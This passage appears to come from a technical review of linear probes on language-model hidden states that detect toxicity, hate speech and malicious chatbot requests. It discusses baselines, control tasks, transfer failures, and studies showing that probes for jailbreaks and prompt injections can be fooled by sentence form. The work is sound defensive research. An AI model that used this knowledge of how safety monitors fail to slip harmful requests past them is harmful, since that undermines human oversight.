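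Sarcastic hate is hard for a similar reason, since its words are often friendly. In *SarcasTraps*, Metin and Keküllüoğlu (2026) collected 479 entries from a Turkish discussion site, mostly from threads about Greeks, Jews, immigrants and refugees. Three annotators labelled each entry for hate and, separately, for sarcasm. In one entry labelled both hateful and sarcastic, the writer pretends to sympathise with Syrians enjoying a beach, saying the war has tired them out.

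Fine-tuning two language models on each of two Turkish hate-speech datasets produced four classifiers. They caught 66% to 82% of the hateful entries without sarcasm, but only 29% to 40% of the sarcastic ones. All four missed the same 41 of the 94 sarcastic hateful entries. Both groups of entries come from the same site and cover the same subjects, so a change of source doesn't explain the drop.

GPT-4.1, prompted without examples, made the opposite mistake. It caught 82% of the sarcastic hate but, judging by its precision and recall, also flagged about 55% of the harmless sarcastic entries, compared with 26% of the harmless entries without sarcasm. None of these classifiers is a linear probe, so a probe's error rates could be very different. Still, a probe trained on ordinary hate-speech data would also struggle with sarcastic hate if that data rarely included friendly words with a hostile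 meaning.

### How much each kind of toxicity depends on single words

Waldis, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned Probing*, measured this dependence for six scores from the Perspective API: general toxicity, profanity, insult, sexually explicit content, identity attack and threat. They used about 22,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. Their measure, word sensitivity, is the score of a prompt's most toxic word minus the score of the whole prompt:

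$$\zeta = \max_{w \in I} t_w - t_I$$

Here $t_I$ is Perspective's score for the prompt *I*, and $t_w$ is its score for the word *w* on its own.

Suppose, with made-up scores, that "That was a damn good film" gets 0.55 for profanity and the word "damn" alone gets 0.80. Then ζ is 0.80 − 0.55 = 0.25, because the score comes from that one word and the context only lowers it. For "I know where your children go to school", the whole sentence might score 0.50 as a threat and its highest-scoring word 0.04. Then ζ is −0.46, because the threat comes from the combination of words.

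On average, ζ was positive for general toxicity, profanity and sexually explicit content, and around zero or negative for insults, identity attacks and threats.

Waldis and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict the same scores from hidden states, which they averaged over all tokens of the prompt. The scores range from 0 to 1, so the probes predicted a number instead of a class. They judged each probe by the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual scores, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means none. They studied more than 20 Llama, OLMo and Mistral models, but their main results are averages over six pretrained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

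Averaged over models and kinds of toxicity, the correlation peaked at 0.83 in the first third of the layers and then declined. At that peak, the probes accounted for roughly 69% of the variation in scores (0.83²). Layer 1 did about as well as layer 23, though the results at layer 23 varied more between training runs. Threats were harder to predict than general toxicity. Probes for sexually explicit content did best in lower layers, while those for identity attacks did best at layer 7. This fits the word-sensitivity results, since a model needs some layers to combine words.

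The pooling method makes words especially easy to read. Before the first layer, each token's vector depends only on which token it is (in models like these, which don't add position information to the vector). If a probe reads the average of these vectors, its score is

$$b + \sum_{v} \frac{n_v}{T}\,(w\cdot e_v)$$

where *T* is the number of tokens, $e_v$ is the vector for vocabulary entry *v*, and $n_v$ counts how often *v* occurs in the text. Each vocabulary entry has one fixed weight, $w\cdot e_v$, so the probe is exactly a weighted word list. Later layers add to these vectors without necessarily erasing them, so a probe higher up may still read much of the same list.

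The labels, which come from Perspective, are a bigger problem. If Perspective relies on single words, a probe that does the same will correlate highly with its scores. The study's examples suggest that Perspective sometimes does. The example of sexually explicit content begins "My butt muscles are so tight", which sounds like a remark about exercise, and the only swear word in the profanity example is a mild "damn". Waldis and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective may be biased or miss some forms of toxicity. The peak in early layers may therefore partly reflect how Perspective scores text, and careful human labels could produce a later peak.

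The lower correlation for threats may also have a purely statistical cause. If a probe's typical error is $\sigma_e$ and the scores have standard deviation $\sigma_t$, the correlation of a least-squares fit is

$$r = \sqrt{1 - \frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_t^2}}$$

If a probe's error is 0.10, its correlation with the scores (*r*) is 0.83 when the scores have a standard deviation of 0.18, but only 0.55 when the standard deviation is 0.12. Threat scores average 0.04, compared with 0.19 for general toxicity, so they probably vary less. A probe could therefore have the same error on threats as on general toxicity and still have a lower correlation.

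Chat training made the probes better at detecting toxicity in the prompt, and the improvement was larger for threats and insults than for kinds of toxicity that depend on single words. The chat version of a model is therefore worth trying alongside the base version for detecting threats.

The researchers also tested whether OLMo uses this information by skipping one of layers 2 to 10 at a time while the model generated text. On average, skipping a layer made the most toxic of 25 continuations 2.0 points more toxic, presumably on a scale of 100. Skipping layer 7 raised toxicity by 6.2 points. The increase reached 16 points for profanity but was small for threats. Waldis and colleagues conclude that information about toxic input helps the model avoid toxic output. But skipping a layer removes everything the layer computes, so the experiment can't show that losing the toxicity information caused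 the increase.

### Tracing a toxicity probe back to word features

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, looked for the computations that produce a probe's score. They replaced the MLP steps of Gemma-2-2B with a transcoder, a trained substitute that splits their computation into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers can often guess what a feature detects from the texts that activate it. For each prompt, the team traced which features contributed to the score of a toxicity or sentiment probe applied to the last token.

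They then tried to predict the probe's score from a list of which features were present, using 100 prompts for each concept. This worked well for toxicity, where the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores was above 0.66 at every layer and peaked at 0.86. Most of the predictive power came from two features in the first layer, each present in about half the prompts. One responded to insults about someone's intelligence and the other to swear words and slurs. Knowing whether these two features were present was nearly enough to tell which side of the threshold the prediction fell on.

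For sentiment, the same method explained at most 23% of the variation in the probe's score, and only 8% at the probe's best layer. The feature with the largest weight appeared in 87 of the 100 film reviews and was about equally active in positive and negative ones. Another feature responded to superlatives, even when they were part of a name. Palit and colleagues suggest that sentiment depends on negation, metaphor and other properties of whole sentences, which a list of features doesn't capture.

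The toxicity dataset, ParaDetox, contributed to this contrast. It pairs each toxic sentence with a polite version of it. Palit and colleagues correctly argue that this prevents a probe from using the topic as a clue, but the rude words are often the main difference between the two versions. A dataset of implicit hate might give a very different result.

The sentiment probes were also surprisingly weak. On short film reviews from SST-2, they reached 80.1% with Gemma-2-2B and 63.0% with Llama-3.2-1B, while the toxicity probes reached 90.0% and 90.9%. Di Palma and colleagues got 93.5% on SST-2 from the last token of a Llama model of the same size. Palit and colleagues found their toxicity direction by subtracting the average hidden state for harmless text from the average for toxic text, and their sentiment direction by subtracting the negative average from the positive one. This simpler method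 may not have worked well for sentiment, and a well-fitted sentiment probe might be easier to explain.

Feature names can also be misleading. The feature present in 87 film reviews is the same one that supposedly detects swear words and slurs. Film reviews don't contain that many swear words, so the feature must respond to something broader.

Another experiment in the study tested whether the probe's score and the model's next word depended on different features. Removing the features that contributed only to the probe lowered the average toxicity score from 102.5 to 41.3 but never changed the next word. Removing those that contributed only to the next word always changed that word but barely affected the toxicity score. A toxicity probe can therefore respond to an insult in the input even if the insult has no effect on what the model is about to write. That is useful for monitoring, but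 it also means the probe may flag a neutral report that quotes the insult.

### Is sentiment the simpler task?

Judging the sentiment of a film review can require reading whole phrases, even though high scores make the task look simple. For example, "clever" is usually praise, but a reviewer who writes that a film "is never as clever as it thinks" is criticising it. Recognising "idiot" as abusive takes much less computation than recognising that criticism.

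In Jin and colleagues' layer-by-layer tests of LLaMA-2-13B, probe accuracy rose about twice as much between the first and middle layers on film reviews as on HateEval. The sentiment probes therefore gained more from the model's processing of context, and their final scores are high partly because the model does that processing well.

Toxicity datasets mix texts of very different difficulty. Suppose a probe catches 97% of toxic texts that contain open abuse and 70% of those that don't. If 80% of a dataset's toxic texts contain open abuse, the probe catches 91.6% of all its toxic texts. If only 20% do, the same probe catches 75.4%. A difference in this mix may be one reason why the Implicit Hate Corpus, which leaves out explicit hate, was harder than SBIC.

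Calling a text "simple" can mean that a probe scores high on it or that the model needs little computation to process it. Film reviews are simple in the first sense, open abuse can be simple in both, and implicit hate is often simple in neither.

### A bag-of-words baseline on the same split

The simplest check is to train a logistic regression on word counts, without information about word order. Its input is how often each vocabulary word occurs in a text, usually with less weight on common words. This baseline must use the same training and test texts as the probe and needs its own tuning.

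Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) did this in *Structured but Silent* for probes that predict three yes-or-no properties of a request to a chatbot, such as whether answering it requires outside information. A prediction counted as correct only if all three answers were right, so guessing would score 12.5%. Their word-count baseline also used pairs of neighbouring words, and a second baseline used sentence embeddings. They tested the probes and both baselines on ordinary requests and on requests with misleading wording. One misleading request mentions a report titled "Current Stock", which suggests a need for live data, but the request already contains the answer.

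| Test set | Word counts | Sentence embeddings | Probes on four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 83.3% | 84.1% | 92.5–94.8% |
| Misleading wording | 38.6% | 37.3% | 58.2–62.3% |

Word counts alone reach 83%, so the probes' 94% shouldn't be credited entirely to an understanding of requests. The probes do detect something beyond word counts, because they beat the baselines by about 20 points on requests with misleading wording. But their own scores drop by 30 to 34 points on those requests, so they still rely heavily on wording.

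If a toxicity probe and a word-count baseline score almost the same, their overall scores don't show that the probe uses more than single words. It may still do so, and checking the texts the baseline gets wrong can help to find out. Suppose that on 1,000 test texts the baseline is right on 880 and the probe on 910. The probe might correct 60 of the baseline's 120 errors and make 30 new ones, or correct 35 and make only 5 new ones. Its accuracy is 91% in both cases, but in the first it correctly classifies half of the texts the baseline gets wrong. Some of those 120 texts will have wrong labels, so someone should read them before drawing conclusions.

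A probe on the average of the input vectors, before the first layer, is a second word-based baseline. It takes almost no extra compute because the pipeline already produces those vectors. Comparing it with probes at later layers shows how much the model's processing adds. A last-token probe at that point would read only the final token, so its score wouldn't reflect the rest of the text.

### Control tasks with random labels

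A probe with many weights may learn labels that have nothing to do with the model's knowledge. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks to detect this. They studied tasks that give each word a label, such as its part of speech. For the control task, they assigned every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe can succeed at the control task only by memorising which word has which label. Selectivity is the difference between the probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task.

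Toxicity labels apply to whole texts, so the method needs some changes. If every text gets its own random label, any probe will score about 50% on held-out texts, because there is no pattern to learn. A much higher score would point to a mistake in the pipeline, but a score of 50% reveals little about the probe.

A control task closer to Hewitt and Liang's gives each vocabulary word a random value of +1 or −1 and labels each text by whether its words' values add up to more than zero. These labels depend on the words in a text but are otherwise arbitrary. If the probe predicts them well on held-out texts, it can learn an arbitrary word list from these hidden states, so its toxicity score could also come from a word list.

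Waldis and colleagues checked their results with selectivity and found the same pattern across layers. That makes memorisation an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show that their probes use context. The word "idiot" predicts toxicity, so a probe that learns only this word can easily pass a control task.

### Minimal pairs that keep the words and change the meaning

Minimal pairs test directly whether a probe reads context. These two sentences contain exactly the same words:

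- "He said women are stupid and I objected."
- "I said women are stupid and he objected."

In the first, the writer opposes the insult, and in the second, the writer made it. A classifier based on single-word counts must give both sentences the same score. For a probe, the difference is

$$s_B - s_A = w\cdot(h_B - h_A)$$

where $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the hidden states for the first and second sentence. The constant *b* cancels out. If the difference is close to zero for most pairs, the probe ignores the change in meaning.

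It's best to report both the share of pairs in which the harmful sentence scores higher and the share in which the probe classifies both sentences correctly. Guessing would give 50% on the first measure and 25% on the second, and only the second depends on the threshold. A probe may rank nearly every pair correctly and still flag both sentences. In that case, its scores reflect context, but too weakly to put the harmless sentence below the threshold.

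A pair of sentences, one abusive and one harmless, tests whether a probe reads context only if both use the same words or the harmless one contains the abusive word. ParaDetox keeps the topic and changes the rude words, so a word list can do very well on it. People other than the probe's developers should also label the pairs, since the meaning of an invented sentence isn't always as clear as its writer intended.

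### Functional tests and identity terms

HateCheck (Röttger et al., 2021) is a ready-made set of tests for hate-speech classifiers. It groups short sentences by the ability they test. Some groups contain slurs, implicit insults or misspelled hate. Others contain harmless sentences that are easy to confuse with hate, such as reclaimed slurs, denials of hateful claims, and counter-speech that quotes an attack.

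The score for each group is more useful than the overall score. More than two thirds of the sentences are hateful, so a classifier that flags everything would be right more than two thirds of the time while failing every harmless group. A probe that catches 95% of the slurs but wrongly flags 70% of the counter-speech is probably responding to single words. Since the sentences are short and follow templates, a high score doesn't guarantee good results on real comments. A low score is more informative, although the unfamiliar style may contribute to it.

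Names of groups need a test of their own because they can become signs of toxicity without being abusive. Suppose that 30% of training comments with the word "gay" are toxic, compared with 8% of comments without it. If no other feature explains the difference, logistic regression gives the word a weight of

$$\ln\frac{0.30}{0.70} - \ln\frac{0.08}{0.92} \approx 1.6$$

Mentioning the word multiplies the probe's odds of toxicity by about 4.9. A harmless comment that would otherwise get a probability of 0.20 gets 0.55, so the probe flags it at a threshold of 0.5.

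One can measure this effect by putting the names of different groups into the same harmless sentence, such as "My neighbour is ___ and we had dinner together", and comparing the scores. Any difference must come from the group's name. This test complements the earlier count of false flags on real comments that mention each group, which shows how many people the error affects.

### When the two classes come from different publishers

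A probe can also seem to detect meaning when it is picking up the style of a source. On the Sarcasm dataset in Jin and colleagues' study, probes scored about 94%, while chat models that answered the same question in words scored only about 66%. This gap makes the probes seem to detect an understanding of sarcasm that the chat models fail to express.

Misra and Arora built their dataset by taking sarcastic headlines from The Onion, a satirical newspaper, and the others from HuffPost. The label therefore records the publisher, and any difference in style between the two helps the probe. The Onion, for example, is known for headlines about an unnamed "area man". A chat model asked whether a headline is sarcastic gets no examples from this dataset to learn the two styles from.

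The 28-point gap doesn't prove that the probes detect only style, because the chat models may have used a narrower definition of sarcasm, or the instruction may have suited them badly. Testing the probes on headlines from other satirical and serious publications would help show whether they do. A dataset with sarcastic and sincere texts from the same site, like that of Metin and Keküllüoğlu, would be better.

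Palit and colleagues found a similar problem in a probe for reasoning. The probe separated HotpotQA questions, which require several steps, from TriviaQA questions, which ask for a single fact, and it reached 87.6% with Gemma-2-2B. One feature contributed to its score on 71 of the reasoning prompts and on none of the others. It responded to phrases that offer a choice, such as "formal or casual", so the probe was partly detecting the phrasing of HotpotQA questions.

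Toxicity datasets that combine several sources carry the same risk. One way to check is to calculate AUC separately for each source. If AUC is 0.97 on the whole test set but only 0.75 among comments from the same forum, much of the probe's success comes from telling the forums apart.

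## Testing a probe on datasets it was not trained on

A probe usually scores lower on texts from a new source, but the size of the drop varies widely. A strong hate-speech classifier loses 2 to 18 points on new datasets, while some probes for malicious requests fall from 99% accuracy to zero.

### The transfer matrix and leave-one-dataset-out testing

A transfer matrix has one row for each training dataset and one column for each test dataset. Researchers fill it in by training a probe on each dataset and testing it on all of them. The diagonal holds in-dataset scores, and the other cells hold transfer scores. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026) builds such a matrix for hate speech in 14 languages, with a classifier for each language.

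Leave-one-dataset-out testing trains on everything except the test dataset. With datasets $D_1, \dots, D_K$, the score for dataset *i* is

$$\text{LODO}_i = \text{Metric}\big(f_{\text{trained on all } D_j,\ j \neq i},\ D_i\big)$$

A matrix of scores from training on one dataset and testing on another shows which pairs of datasets are compatible. Training on all the datasets but one and testing on the one left out is closer to practice, since a developer with ten labelled datasets would train on more than one.

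Some loss is unavoidable in either test if the datasets define their labels differently, as Jigsaw and HateEval do.

### A shifted score and a wrong direction

A probe can fail on new data in two ways that look alike in accuracy. Suppose the scores of toxic comments follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, while those of harmless comments have mean −1 and the same spread. A threshold at 0 classifies 84% of each class correctly. The difference between a random toxic score and a random harmless one has mean 2 and standard deviation √2, so AUC is

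$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{2}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = 0.92$$

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal value is below *x*.

On a second dataset, both classes score 1.5 higher. On a third, the two classes lie closer together.

| | First dataset | Second dataset | Third dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score, toxic | 1 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| Mean score, harmless | −1 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Toxic texts caught at threshold 0 | 84% | 99% | 62% |
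| Harmless texts passed at threshold 0 | 84% | 31% | 62% |
| Balanced accuracy at threshold 0 | 84% | 65% | 62% |
| AUC | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Balanced accuracy at the best threshold | 84% | 84% | 62% |

The probe's balanced accuracy at the old threshold is almost equally low on the second and third datasets. Moving the threshold to 1.5 completely fixes the problem on the second, but no threshold helps on the third.

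The hidden states explain the difference. If every text in the new dataset differs from the old ones by the same vector *m*, perhaps because tweets are shorter than newspaper comments, then every score changes by the same amount:

$$w\cdot(h+m)+b = (w\cdot h+b) + w\cdot m$$

The gap between a linear probe's average scores for toxic and harmless texts is *w · δ*, where *w* is the probe's weight vector and *δ* is the vector from the average harmless hidden state to the average toxic one. If *δ* has the same length in a new dataset but points further away from *w*, the gap shrinks. The probe still scores toxic texts higher on average as long as the angle between *w* and *δ* is less than 90 degrees. At 90 degrees the gap is zero, and at wider angles the probe scores harmless texts higher on average.

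Many papers omit AUC, but two error rates are enough for a rough estimate. If a probe catches a share *r* of the toxic texts and wrongly flags a share *f* of the harmless ones, and if the scores are roughly normal with equal spread, then

$$d = \Phi^{-1}(r) - \Phi^{-1}(f), \qquad \text{AUC} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

### Hate speech across four datasets

*Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* contains two rows of a transfer matrix. The researchers trained on the Implicit Hate Corpus (IHC) or on SBIC and tested on both of these, on DynaHate and on ToxiGen. These are the macro-F1 scores for NV-Embed, the largest of their embedding models:

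| Trained on | Model | IHC | SBIC | DynaHate | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IHC | Frozen | 79.8% | 72.7% | 65.6% | 76.6% |
| SBIC | Frozen | 63.6% | 85.6% | 66.6% | 77.0% |
| IHC | Fine-tuned | 81.2% | 77.0% | 72.6% | 84.8% |

Only the frozen rows come close to a linear probe, and even there the classifier has two layers.

Reading down a column of such a table shows how much accuracy is lost by training on a different dataset, because the test texts stay the same. On SBIC, the frozen classifier scores 85.6% when trained on SBIC and 72.7% when trained on IHC, a loss of 13 points. On IHC, the loss from training on SBIC instead is 16 points. Because SBIC is the easier dataset, reading along the row understates the loss for the classifier trained on IHC, which drops 7 points, from 79.8% on IHC to 72.7% on SBIC.

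The paper doesn't report AUC for these tests, which would help show whether the threshold or the direction was wrong. But the error rates can be calculated from the accuracy, the macro-F1 and the fact that 29% of IHC tweets are hateful. The classifier trained on SBIC catches about 83% of the hateful IHC tweets and wrongly flags about 43% of the harmless ones. Its accuracy on IHC is 64.5%, lower than the 71% a program would get by never flagging anything. The classifier trained on IHC catches 68% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flags under 10% of the harmless ones.

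Under the normal approximation, these rates correspond to an AUC of about 0.79 for the classifier trained on SBIC and 0.89 for the one trained on IHC. So the scores shifted upwards, but the ranking also got worse, and a new threshold would recover only part of the lost performance. This is consistent with the labels, since SBIC counts anything offensive, while IHC's positive class contains only hate without open abuse.

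Fine-tuning raised scores by about 1 point on IHC and 4 to 8 points on the other three datasets, though it might have been expected to tie the model more closely to its training data. On ToxiGen, NV-Embed fine-tuned on tweets came within 2 points of NV-Embed fine-tuned on ToxiGen's own machine-written statements. On DynaHate, the model fine-tuned on tweets scored 18 points lower than the one fine-tuned on DynaHate.

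The paper's headline result, a gain of 20.35 points on ToxiGen over the best earlier system, comes from this fine-tuned model. The frozen version beats that system by 12 points, so more than half of the gain is due to a better starting model. The researchers found no mention of the four datasets in the embedding models' training details, although such descriptions are rarely complete.

In-dataset scores poorly predicted scores on other datasets. A fine-tuned Llama3-8B reached 78.4% on IHC, less than a point below a frozen Stella embedding model, but on SBIC it scored 60.1% to Stella's 72.4%.

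Transfer scores also vary more from one training run to the next. For the frozen E5 model, the standard deviation over five runs was 0.9 points on IHC and 6.7 points on SBIC. A transfer score from one run can therefore be far from the average.

Earlier systems also scored lower on datasets they were not trained on. Most of those from 2022 to 2025 fine-tuned BERT or RoBERTa with contrastive learning, which moves the model's representations of related texts closer together and those of other texts further apart. ImpCon (2022) paired posts with statements of what they imply, LAHN (2024) concentrated on easily confused posts with opposite labels, and CCL (2025) chose its training pairs from the model's own mistakes. Contrastive systems trained on IHC scored 77% to 81% on IHC, but 55% to 68% on SBIC and 50% to 63% on DynaHate. Switching LAHN from BERT to RoBERTa raised its IHC score by 2 points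 but lowered its DynaHate score by almost 7. ImpCon scored 60.7% on SBIC in its original paper and 54.6% when a later team reran it, although its two IHC scores were within half a point of each other.

### Does a more flexible classifier transfer better?

A nonlinear classifier might capture more of the concept than a linear one, or it might just fit the training dataset's peculiarities more closely. Schröder and colleagues tested this on three of the same kinds of data, but their classifiers detect which group a text mentions or attacks, so the results concern identity rather than toxicity. They compared a linear layer with a small neural network on the same hidden states and reported the network's area under the precision-recall curve minus the linear layer's, averaged over several model families.

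| Trained on | Tested on Jigsaw | Tested on SBIC | Tested on IHC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw | +0.12 | +0.05 | +0.04 |
| SBIC | −0.06 | −0.06 | −0.14 |
| IHC | +0.03 | +0.02 | −0.01 |

The network scores higher than the linear probe on every test dataset when both are trained on Jigsaw, and lower when both are trained on SBIC. Jigsaw has 10 to 20 times as many training texts as the other two datasets, which would help the network more because it has more weights. SBIC's inconsistent labels may also contribute to the difference.

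In one exception to the averages, the network trained on SBIC with Llama-3.2-1B beat the linear layer on Jigsaw by 0.16. The choice of models also favours the network, because the team mostly picked families in which the network had already done better. The team published only the differences between the two classifiers for the transfer tests, so readers can't tell how well either one transferred. A linear probe is still the sensible first choice for a dataset of SBIC's size.

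### Why a low cosine between two probes proves little

Comparing two probe directions takes much less work than relabelling and testing on new data, but even probes trained on portions of one dataset can have a low cosine similarity. The average was 0.25 for Wehner and Fritz's ten toxicity probes.

*DAPI* (2025), which uses probe directions to make models less toxic, reports an average similarity of about 0.36 between directions for different categories of toxicity, and close to 0.76 between those for insult and obscenity. Directions for different categories in one study can therefore be more similar than directions for the same category in another.

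Splitting each dataset in half provides a baseline. If the noise in each probe is independent, the cosine between two noisy directions understates the cosine between the underlying ones, and dividing by the within-dataset cosines corrects for this:

$$\cos_{\text{true}} \approx \frac{c_{AB}}{\sqrt{c_{AA}\,c_{BB}}}$$

Here $c_{AB}$ is the cosine between a probe from dataset A and one from dataset B, and $c_{AA}$ and $c_{BB}$ are the cosines between probes from two halves of the same dataset. All the probes must be trained on the same number of texts. With made-up values of $c_{AB}$ = 0.20, $c_{AA}$ = 0.25 and $c_{BB}$ = 0.36, the corrected cosine is $0.20/\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.36}$ = 0.67. The two directions would then have a lot in common, even though their uncorrected cosine is low. The correction becomes unstable when the within-dataset cosines are close to zero, and it can't replace a test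 on real texts.

### Malicious requests: the collapse in *False Sense of Security*

The most worrying transfer results come from probes for malicious chatbot requests, such as questions about making weapons, rather than probes for hateful text. Wang and colleagues trained probes on the last token's hidden state in the last layer of seven chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe was a support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples of either class. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and the malicious ones came from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The team drew 500 prompts from large datasets.

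They then tested each of the 14 probes on three datasets it had not seen. The ranges cover the seven models:

| Malicious training prompts | In-dataset accuracy | HarmBench (malicious) | AdvBench (malicious) | Dolly (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% | 79.2–87.6% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4% | 0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% | 89.0–95.2% |

Larger models did no better. The worst result on HarmBench, 0%, came from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

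Wang and colleagues suspected that the probes had learned superficial patterns, and they ran three experiments to find out which.

In the first, they trained naive Bayes classifiers on counts of single words and short word sequences. These scored 84% to 100% in-dataset, and most scored above 95%. Surface wording is therefore nearly enough to separate the training datasets, but this doesn't prove that the probes relied on it. The team reported only in-dataset scores for these classifiers, so it is unclear whether they would also have scored much worse on HarmBench.

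In the second experiment, GPT-4o rewrote malicious prompts so that they became harmless but kept their grammatical form. For example, a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes, this time trained on the original malicious dataset together with Alpaca or Dolly, classified only 8% to 37% of these rewrites as harmless. When GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless rewrites into a different form, the figure rose to between 83% and 100%. The content was equally harmless both times, so the sentence form must have caused most of the errors.

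This is the strongest evidence in the paper, but the probes could have fit the training data by learning little besides form. Every training prompt that sounded like AdvBench was malicious, so form predicted the label as well as content did. The instructions to GPT-4o also called for similar-sounding replacements and gave "lauder clothes" as a substitute for "launder money", so some rewrites probably read oddly.

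The third experiment used the safe prompts in XSTest, which are innocent questions containing alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. The probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of them.

Changing the setup made little difference. Accuracy on AdvBench stayed between 23% and 46% for the three models tested, whether the probe used hidden states from the first, middle or last layer. Logistic regression and a small neural network did as badly as the support vector machine on the harmless rewrites. Probes trained on base models did about as badly as those trained on chat models.

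### What accuracy near zero means

From all this, Wang and colleagues conclude that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing. Their results don't establish that much.

HarmBench and AdvBench contain only malicious prompts, and Dolly contains only harmless ones. AUC requires both classes, so it is undefined on each of these datasets alone. A probe that catches only 10% of HarmBench might still separate malicious prompts from harmless ones very well but have a threshold that is far too high.

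Comparing how often a probe flags the malicious prompts in HarmBench and the harmless ones in Dolly gives some idea of how well it ranks malicious prompts above harmless ones. If the threshold were the only problem, the probe should still flag a larger share of the malicious prompts. The Llama-3.1-8B probe trained with BeaverTailsEval does, flagging 29% of HarmBench and 14% of Dolly, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.65. But 9 of the 14 probes flag a larger share of Dolly than of HarmBench, and for those, lowering the threshold probably wouldn't be enough.

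The probe missed every prompt in HarmBench but flagged a tenth of Dolly. A probe that had found no useful information would flag both datasets at similar rates, so this result suggests that the probe learned a clear but wrong rule. That rule may be based on the format of the prompts. Alpaca contains mostly commands, such as instructions to write or list something, while the two malicious training sets contain mostly questions, so a probe could separate them by treating questions as malicious. It would then miss most of the harmful requests in HarmBench and AdvBench, which are phrased as commands, and flag some of Dolly's many innocent questions. Wang and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly, but it fits their numbers and their finding about sentence form.

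When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether a prompt was safe, accuracy was 96.5% to 100% on all four datasets tested, including HarmBench. This doesn't show that the last hidden state of a bare prompt already contains the answer, because the instruction may trigger computation that wouldn't otherwise happen.

Maruyama and Pace reused the rewritten prompts in an exploratory, unreviewed post on the forum LessWrong. They tracked directions for seven kinds of harm, including hate speech, through the training of the open model Olmo 3 7B. On ordinary held-out prompts, AUC was already about 0.9 very early in training, so these prompts can be separated without any understanding. When they compared the harmful prompts with harmless rewrites of the same form, AUC started between about 0.5 and 0.7 and tended to rise during training. If that holds up, a trained model's hidden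 states do separate harmful from harmless content within the same sentence form. Some of Wang and colleagues' false flags would then come from the choice of threshold, with the harmless rewrites scoring above it but below the harmful originals.

A better way to score test sets that contain only malicious texts is to compare each one with the same pool of harmless texts. David and Fomin did this to get an AUC for each of their nine malicious datasets, although only four of their benchmarks contained both classes. Differences in style between the malicious dataset and the pool still affect the AUC, so this method can't remove a format confound.

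### Leaving out one of 18 datasets

A probe trained on one harmless and one malicious source is likely to learn a shortcut. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) used 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The datasets cover harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract secrets, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in emails or other material that a chatbot processes. Like Wang and colleagues' study, this one isn't about hateful text.

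With ordinary cross-validation, logistic regression on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUC of 0.996. With each dataset left out in turn, AUC over all held-out predictions was 0.912. For the other three models in the main comparison, the loss ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. Six of the datasets have official test splits, so Fomin could also compare accuracy on new texts from a known source with accuracy on a source the probe had never seen:

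| Dataset | Known source | Unseen source |
|---|---|---|
| Mosscap (attempts to extract a password) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav (mixed) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire (mixed) | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (ordinary emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard (mixed) | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset (mixed) | 80.2% | 77.7% |

Enron shows how such a loss can arise. Its emails are all harmless, but a probe trained without them flagged 17% as malicious. Two other datasets in the collection consist partly or wholly of emails with hidden attacks, so without Enron, almost every email in the training data was malicious. The probe could therefore learn to treat the email format itself as a sign of malicious content.

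Fomin found that a linear classifier could identify the source dataset of 89% of prompts from their hidden states. Removing the 16 directions that best identified the dataset lowered accuracy at detecting attacks in unseen datasets by 1.75 points on average, while removing random directions changed almost nothing. The effect varied by dataset, with accuracy rising by 21 points on one email dataset and falling by 34 on a dataset of attacks through software tools. The directions that identify a dataset therefore overlap with those that identify an attack. None of the seven standard fixes that Fomin tried eliminated the drop in accuracy on unseen datasets.

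HarmBench remained difficult, with 42.8% accuracy. That is still a large improvement on Wang and colleagues' probes for the same model and layer. Theirs caught 7.5% or 29% of HarmBench, depending on the training set, and wrongly flagged 6% or 14% of Dolly. Fomin's caught 42.8% and wrongly flagged 0.4% of Dolly. A lower threshold catches more malicious prompts only by also flagging more harmless ones, so a better threshold can't explain an improvement in both. The more varied training data is the likeliest reason, which counts against the claim that shallow patterns are inherent to probing. (The comparison is rough. The two studies read different tokens, and some harmless prompts appear in more than one of Fomin's datasets, which may have helped on Dolly.)

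A leave-one-out score overstates how well a probe generalizes if a dataset similar to the omitted one stays in the training set. For example, AdvBench and HarmBench both contain direct harmful requests, and when Fomin left out both at once, accuracy on the pair fell from 71% to 45%.

A probe's accuracy on a new dataset also depends on the model and on which token the probe reads. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B detected 98.9% of the attacks through software tools, while one on Qwen-3.5-2B detected none. Reading the final token of the prompt template instead of the end of the user's message raised accuracy on HarmBench from 43% to 65%, but lowered it on one email dataset from 71% to 29%.

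Fomin's data contain both failures from the worked example. Among the six datasets with both classes, AUC ranged from 0.655 to 0.994, so the ranking was poor on some of them. The threshold with the best F1 ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. On Deepset, where 37% of prompts are malicious, using the default threshold of 0.5 instead of the best one lowered F1 by 8 points. On BIPIA, where 95% are malicious, the best threshold was also 0.01, but this is weak evidence of a shift because flagging every prompt there gives an F1 of 0.98.

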